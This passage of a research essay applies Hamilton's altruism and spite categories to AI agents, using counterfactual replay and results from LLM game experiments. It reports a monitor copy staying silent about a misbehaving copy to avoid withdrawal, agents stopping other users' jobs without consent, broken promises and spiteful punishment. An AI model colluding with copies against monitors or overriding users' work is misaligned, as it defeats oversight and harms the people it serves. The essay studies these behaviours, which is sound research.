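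Even when relatedness is defined, it may not predict what training does. The robots' genes for sharing could spread because the program copied a robot's whole set of genes, including those that had played no part in earning the food. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form strengthens only the actions an agent took. If two copies each train on their own reward, the one that fixes the bug loses 2 points, so training discourages fixing bugs. The other copy has the same pattern for fixing bugs but wasn't using it, so its 5 points don't strengthen that pattern. Training therefore discourages the fix even though the copies gain 3 points in total. If they share one reward, the fix earns 3 points and training encourages it. The result depends on whether the copies share a reward, and identical weights aren't enough.

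Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion about an AI that monitors another copy of itself. A monitor that wants reward for its own task has no reason to protect a misbehaving copy, because it earns reward by reporting the copy. A monitor that wants influence through deployment might keep quiet, because developers who learned of the misbehaviour could withdraw the model that both copies run on. Each monitor has the same weights as the copy it watches, but only the second has a common interest with that copy.

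The unit can also be smaller than a copy. A return-on-the-action seeker chooses each action for the reward credited to that action, so its aims at earlier and later points in the same task can conflict. When the only reward comes at the end, the conflict disappears and the agent behaves like one that wants reward for the whole task. Redwood Research doesn't think such divisions add much safety, because an agent that gained control of the reward through one action could easily reward the other actions that had helped.

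Biologists count a *Copidosoma* soldier and her identical sister as two individuals because one can grow up and breed while the other dies. Copies of a commercial model usually can't have separate fates, since the developer updates and withdraws them together, and closing one copy at the end of a task doesn't make the model any rarer. If retention stands in for fitness, it therefore makes sense to treat the whole model as the actor, and a favour between its copies as something it does for itself. Each copy can be an actor if the stand-in is individual reward, because each has its own score, but we can then infer little from the label about which models will last.

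Copies that keep their own memories are harder to classify. Rana and Singh count prompts, memories and tools among the things that later versions can inherit. Suppose two copies start with the same weights, and one writes itself a note to help teammates while the other writes a note to refuse. If the developer gives future agents the notes of whichever copy did better, the shared weights don't affect the outcome. The notes vary, get copied and compete. In their notes, the two copies are no more alike than strangers. If the first copy gives up 2 points so that the other gains 5, the note to refuse is more likely to be passed on.

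## Measuring whether an AI agent's act helps or harms

DuVal couldn't rule out that the manakins that became helpers were better birds to begin with, because the same bird can't be observed both helping and not helping over the same period. Experiments on AI agents can avoid this problem because an agent's surroundings are usually software. An experimenter can save the whole system just before an act and run it forward from that point many times, with and without the act.

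A test that uses this to place an act in Hamilton's table has six steps:

1. Name the actor and every recipient whose success the act might change.
2. Choose a success measure and the time span over which to count it.
3. Fix the baseline, which is what the actor does instead in the runs without the act.
4. Restore the saved state and run the future many times with the act and many times with the baseline.
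5. For the actor and each recipient, subtract the average result without the act from the average with it, and work out the margin of error.
6. Label the act only if both effects are clearly different from zero.

### Repeating the same moment

Researchers who study why agents fail at tasks already do something like step 4. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds and correct stock records. Their program repeats every action in a failed run up to a chosen point and checks that the agent sees exactly the same thing at each step. It then replaces the original action with a different one and lets the same agent carry on by itself, five times. Canale and Soulis also do five runs with the original action unchanged, a set they call a placebo, and subtract its success rate from that of the runs with the replacement action.

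The placebo is necessary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a run that failed once may succeed the next time. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) reran failed attempts by teams of AI assistants to place a group order or booking that honoured one user's request. When they put one agent in charge of the checkout, 47% of the failed runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but 46% succeeded in the placebo, where they changed nothing. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. Without the placebo, putting one agent in charge would also have looked useful.

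An experimenter can't always restore everything. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services among the obstacles. If an agent emails a real customer, the customer will still remember the email after the experimenter restores the software.

Other agents can also hide an act's effect by making up for its absence. Suppose three agents are each ready to restart a crashed job. If the experimenter removes one agent's restart, another agent steps in and the job's owner loses nothing. Each agent's help then has no measurable effect, although the owner would lose the job if all three did nothing. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed system for investigating incidents among AI agents, deals with the same problem for harm. It compares the harm that would be avoided by removing agents one at a time with the harm that would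 be avoided by removing the whole set. Without this comparison, someone could spread a harmful act over several agents so that none of them appeared to make a difference.

Investigators can also hold the other agents' behaviour fixed when they remove the act. For Hamilton's table it seems better to let the other agents react, because the lifetime rule counts everything that follows from an act. But an effect of zero then means only that the act made no difference in that group.

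### One task and ten tasks

Suppose an agent interrupts its own work to summarise a long document for a teammate, and the experimenter measures success by each agent's task score. On the current task, the summary lowers the agent's score by 0.4 points and raises the teammate's by 1.1.

Over ten tasks, the teammate often returns the favour. Each favour takes 0.4 from the giver and gives 1.1 to the receiver, and sending the summary brings the agent an extra 0.9 favours on average. The agent therefore gains 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.4, or about 0.6, and the teammate gains 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.7.

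The experimenter has to estimate these averages. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 over one task and 3 over ten tasks, the estimates and their 95% margins might look like this.

| Time span | Reruns with the act, and without | Agent | Teammate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 100 of each | −0.4 ± 0.3 | +1.1 ± 0.3 | Altruism |
| Ten tasks | 100 of each | +0.6 ± 0.8 | +0.7 ± 0.8 | Unclear |
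| Ten tasks | 400 of each | +0.6 ± 0.4 | +0.7 ± 0.4 | Mutual benefit |

Over the longer time span, the act counts as mutual benefit instead of altruism, as happened with the bird that inherited a territory. The test also needs more runs, because chance has a larger effect over a longer period and halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs.

Some games for language models already have the right structure for such a test. In the donation game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), nine agents play for up to 36 rounds and can gossip about who gave. Each gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, so by these payoffs alone it is altruism. But if gossip leads others to reward generous agents, the giver gains overall once a gift brings back more than a fifth of a gift. The payoff table doesn't show whether this happens, but rerunning the game from just before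 the gift could.

### Restraint and the choice of baseline

So far, the agent could either help its teammate or do nothing for it. Now suppose the two also share a computing allowance. An agent that takes all of it gains 0.8 over the ten tasks, and its teammate loses 0.5. Each cell below gives the effect on the agent, then the effect on the teammate.

| Act | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with taking the allowance |
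|---|---|---|
| Leave the allowance alone | 0, 0: no label | −0.8, +0.5: altruism |
| Leave it alone and send the summary | +0.6, +0.7: mutual benefit | −0.2, +1.2: altruism |
| Take the allowance | +0.8, −0.5: selfishness | 0, 0: no label |

With the second baseline, restraint counts as helping others at a loss to the agent, so the summary is again part of an altruistic act. The experimenter would need about 1,700 runs of each kind to be sure of the −0.2. Both columns are correct. The first suits a question about what the agent adds to the group, and the second suits a group whose agents normally take whatever they can.

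A company could make its agent look generous by waiting for the results and then choosing a greedy agent as the baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risk of agents' actions, has a sensible rule to prevent this. The contract must name the default action in advance, and the operator can't change it after seeing the price.

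Another baseline is what the agent usually does in the same situation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes an operation of this kind, which has the model decide again from the same state. This baseline makes the effects of habitual acts look small. If the agent would have sent the summary in 90% of reruns, making it certain to do so lowers its score on the current task by only 0.04 points instead of 0.4. The sign is the same, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many runs.

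### Counterfactual harm and benefit

The machine learning paper *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a similar comparison to define harm to people. It counts an act as harmful to someone if that person would have been better off under a default action, and as beneficial if they would have been worse off.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive. But Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms 10% of all patients, because half of those it kills would have survived without it.

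| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died, but recover (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Would have recovered, but die (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Change in the survival rate | +30 points | +30 points |

Richens and colleagues proved that the average effect of an act equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Hamilton's table uses only the difference, so both treatments get a plus for the recipient. An agent's act can likewise help its teammate on average and still harm it in many runs. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate as the proportion of individuals who do worse under the action that is better on average.

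The harm rate would be useful to report next to a label, but it is harder to measure than an average because it requires knowing what would have happened to the same individual otherwise. A patient, for example, can't both take a drug and not take it. Running a model twice from a saved state only partly solves this problem. An experimenter can reuse the same random numbers in both runs, but they no longer represent the same chance events once the model has processed different text.

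Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found another problem, which appears when there are more than two options. They score the outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and compare three imaginary courses of action:

| | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
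| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with nothing, at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and at least two thirds do better with nothing than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that harmed no more people than it helped could therefore go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing. Comparing average effects can't produce such a cycle, and here the three options have equal averages. This is a good reason to base the signs in Hamilton's table on average effects, as the test does.

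The default can also be a level of well-being instead of an action. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) uses the customary 20% as the default for restaurant tips. A customer who leaves $10 on a bill of $50 hasn't harmed the waiter, even if she could have left $15, but one who leaves $5 has. For agents that share a computing allowance, the default might be an equal share.

### Games played for points

In a game with fixed rules, researchers can often work out the effects of a move from the payoffs without rerunning anything. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used six such games, with 100 trials for each model and game. In its public goods game, four players can each keep their points or put them in a pot, which the game doubles and splits equally. A player that puts in 100 points loses 50 overall and gives each of the others 50, so in a single round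 contributing is altruism.

The researchers compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated.

| Model family | Prisoner's dilemma: ordinary, reasoning | Public goods: ordinary, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
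| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The differences between companies are as large as the effect of reasoning. When the researchers repeated the public goods game for ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 models earned 740. GPT-4o also contributed less over time when grouped with o1, while o1 contributed more when grouped with GPT-4o. A contribution may therefore benefit the contributor in later rounds, so its label could differ over ten rounds and over one. Testing this would require rerunning the game with a single contribution changed.

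Other games let a model give up points to reduce another player's score. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a choice of four options, each of which set the model's own points and another model's. In one version, the options' Hamilton labels depend heavily on the baseline used.

| Option | Own points, other's points | Compared with both getting nothing | Compared with option A |
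|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | Mutual benefit | None |
| B | 4, 1 | Mutual benefit | Spite |
| C | 2, −2 | Selfishness | Spite |
| D | −1, −6 | Spite | Spite |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. In a similar version of the game, Claude justified B partly as good for both models. That is true compared with nothing, but in this version B gives the chooser 1 point less than A and the other model 6 points less. Llama 4 Maverick went further and moved to options that heavily penalised its opponent, even when this lowered its own score.

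In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the victims had behaved unfairly. One player split 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points could then give up as many as 9 to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. An observer who gives up 9 points to punish a 16–14 split keeps 1, and the first player loses 16, so measured in points the act is spite. The models punished more often than people did and were less deterred by losing points. They treated a 16–14 split almost as harshly as a 20–10 one. The 4,068 AI agents in the study were four models prompted with different descriptions of a person, so the sample is less varied than it sounds.

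Punishment among people can benefit the punisher by making others contribute more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such benefit among language models. When players could fine each other, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, but the models' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32. Some models fined the players who had contributed most. In groups like these, a fine probably remains harmful to both the punisher and the player fined (−/−) over the whole game.

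### A fourfold table of broken promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Hamilton's table. The researchers told a model what it and the other players had publicly promised to do in a game, then asked for its real move in private. They wrote the promises, so every model faced the same situations. On average, nine models playing six games broke their promises 56.6% of the time.

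Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by their effects on the model's own payoff and on the group's welfare. They then calculated how often models made each kind of move when the game allowed it.

| Own payoff | Group's welfare | Their name | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises or stays the same | Win-win | 72.9% |
| Rises | Falls | Selfish | 38.4% |
| Falls or stays the same | Rises | Altruistic | 27.7% |
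| Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | Sabotaging | 19.3% |

The names resemble Hamilton's but cover different acts. In the bar game, going out is worth 10 if fewer than half of the players go. Suppose one of five players has promised to go, and a second goes too after promising to stay at home. The second player gains 10 and changes nobody else's payoff. This act counts as win-win here, but it is not a social act in Hamilton's table.

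"Altruistic" moves needn't lower the player's own payoff either. In the fishing game, three players get nothing if they catch more than nine fish in total. If two have promised to catch 5 and 4, and the third has promised to catch 1, the third can save the lake by catching none, which keeps the total at nine. The third player gets nothing whether it catches 1 or none.

The baseline is also doubtful, because Shi and colleagues calculate every effect as if all the other players kept their promises, when models broke more than half of theirs. In another game, everybody loses 5 unless someone volunteers, in which case volunteers get 0 and the others get 1 each. If only one model promises to volunteer and it then doesn't, the researchers classify this as sabotage. But breaking the promise is worth it if the model thinks the chance that somebody else will volunteer is more than five in six. The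 researchers acknowledge that some "sabotage" may be failed free-riding.

### What the points were worth

The points in these games existed only in prompts. The researchers tested finished models without training them on the results, so a model that gave away all its points was no more likely to be changed or withdrawn. In the study of broken promises, the prompt told each model to maximise its payout, so a high rate of selfish moves partly measures how well the models followed instructions.

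Experiments on people can use real stakes. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could give up their own tokens to cut another person's bonus, destroying five of that person's tokens for each one they spent.

Some games for language models report "survival", but a model that "dies" in one game can still play the next. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had a survival rate of 100% in its basic settings, an average payoff of 79.8% and a morality score of 20.1%.

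### Agents that share a budget

Paliskara and colleagues tested five models in 77 scenarios closer to real work, where separate agents served separate users. In one group of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent and shared an overnight budget for running jobs. In one such scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens of AI output but had a budget of 100 million.

Any agent could stop anyone's job. The GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. If success means a user's finished work, such an act is selfish when it frees tokens that the agent's own user needs. But runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work in total than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference may have moved tokens to more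 important jobs, or the agents that interfered may simply have been more active. Rerunning the scenario from just before each job was stopped would help separate these explanations.

The most surprising behaviour was inactivity. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something during the run, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. Compared with taking tokens, an agent's apparent restraint in using none of the shared budget is altruism only if it leaves other users with more finished work. Teams of Sonnet 5 agents completed jobs worth 12% of the best possible total, against 32% for a single agent that served everybody, so a lot of this restraint probably helped no one.

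The payoffs were the values of the finished jobs, which the researchers calculated from the records of each run. These values represent something users would care about, although the users were fictional. The agents never saw the values, which weren't used as training rewards.

### Effects and motives

An agent can also do harm without knowing it. When the assistants in Paliskara and colleagues' study placed a group order, somebody had nearly always sent the relevant request to the agent that completed the order. But in about half of the runs for some models, the agent completed the order before the message reached the text it was working from. The order matched the request in 19–36% of those runs, compared with 56–68% when the agent had the message in time.

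*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm from the AI's point of view, as the loss it expects a decision to cause compared with a default. If an agent deletes a file that it wrongly believes nobody needs, the expected harm is zero, but Hamilton's table uses only the actual harm, which may be large.

Researchers who worry about malicious AI use a definition based on motive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". The motive can be a general wish to harm others, a wish for revenge, or hostility to a particular group. By this definition, an agent can be spiteful even if its attempts at harm fail or it benefits from them.

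The same act can be spite under one definition and not the other when agents compete for rank. Suppose the model with more points wins the four-option game. A model that chooses A loses by 5 to 7, and one that chooses B wins by 4 to 1. Choosing B over A is spite if the payoff is measured in points, because both models score lower, but selfishness if it is measured in wins, like a fig wasp's attack on a rival. It is spiteful in the motivational sense only if the model values the other's loss for its own sake, which the choice alone can't show.

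Competition could still lead an agent to value others' losses for their own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this may happen where training rewards sabotage, and suggests selecting agents by their absolute rather than relative performance.

An experimenter has to change the situation to test for such a preference. Taylor says in *Measurement Research Agenda* that a system prefers an outcome if it chooses actions that it believes make the outcome more likely, across a wide range of contexts that includes some unlike its training. If a model gives up points to lower a rival's score but stops when there is no ranking, it probably wanted to win. If it continues without a ranking, an audience or future rounds, spite becomes a better explanation.

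Punishment needs a further check, because developers may want agents to enforce some rules. The models in *Outraged AI* mostly spared players who split the points equally, which suggests norm enforcement or revenge more than a general motive to harm. Asking the models to report their emotions made them punish more. A small change in the prompt can alter how often a model does harm, which is a reason not to infer a fixed motive from one version of a game.

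### The agent, its user and its developer

An AI agent makes many of its sacrifices on someone else's instructions. Suppose a user tells her agent to give half of its computing budget to a colleague's agent, and her project loses 2 points while her colleague's gains 5. If she is the actor and gets nothing back, the act is altruism. Whether the agent itself gains or loses depends on how its success is measured. If it gets the same score as the project, it loses 2 points, but if it also earns 3 points for following instructions, it gains 1.

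The saved state helps to separate the effect of the user's instruction from the effect of the agent's response. An experimenter can measure the instruction's effect by restoring the system to just before it was given and comparing runs with and without it. To measure the effect of the agent's response, the experimenter can restore the system to just after the instruction and compare obedience with refusal. If the agent never shares without being told to, most of the credit for the help should go to the user.

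Developers can be actors in the same way. In another part of their study, Paliskara and colleagues had agents book urgent appointments at a fictional clinic that was already full. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70.5% of patients, and for 95.3% when the researchers added firmer instructions, such as not to send urgent patients elsewhere. The agents made the bookings in both cases, but the researchers caused the improvement by writing the instructions.

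Users can also be recipients. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that advise human experts and takes the expert working alone as the baseline. The system can then do harm only in cases that the expert would have got right alone. This comparison gives the sign of the effect on the recipient, but Hamilton's classification also needs the sign of the effect on the actor. Finding that would require measuring what the system or its developer gains from giving the advice.

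Instructions may also have a lasting effect on the model. Taylor describes experiments in which Maxime Riché trains a model on examples where it helps a spiteful user, then tests it without such a user. If the model still harms others, the original user's instructions can no longer explain the harm, and it is natural to treat the model itself as the actor.
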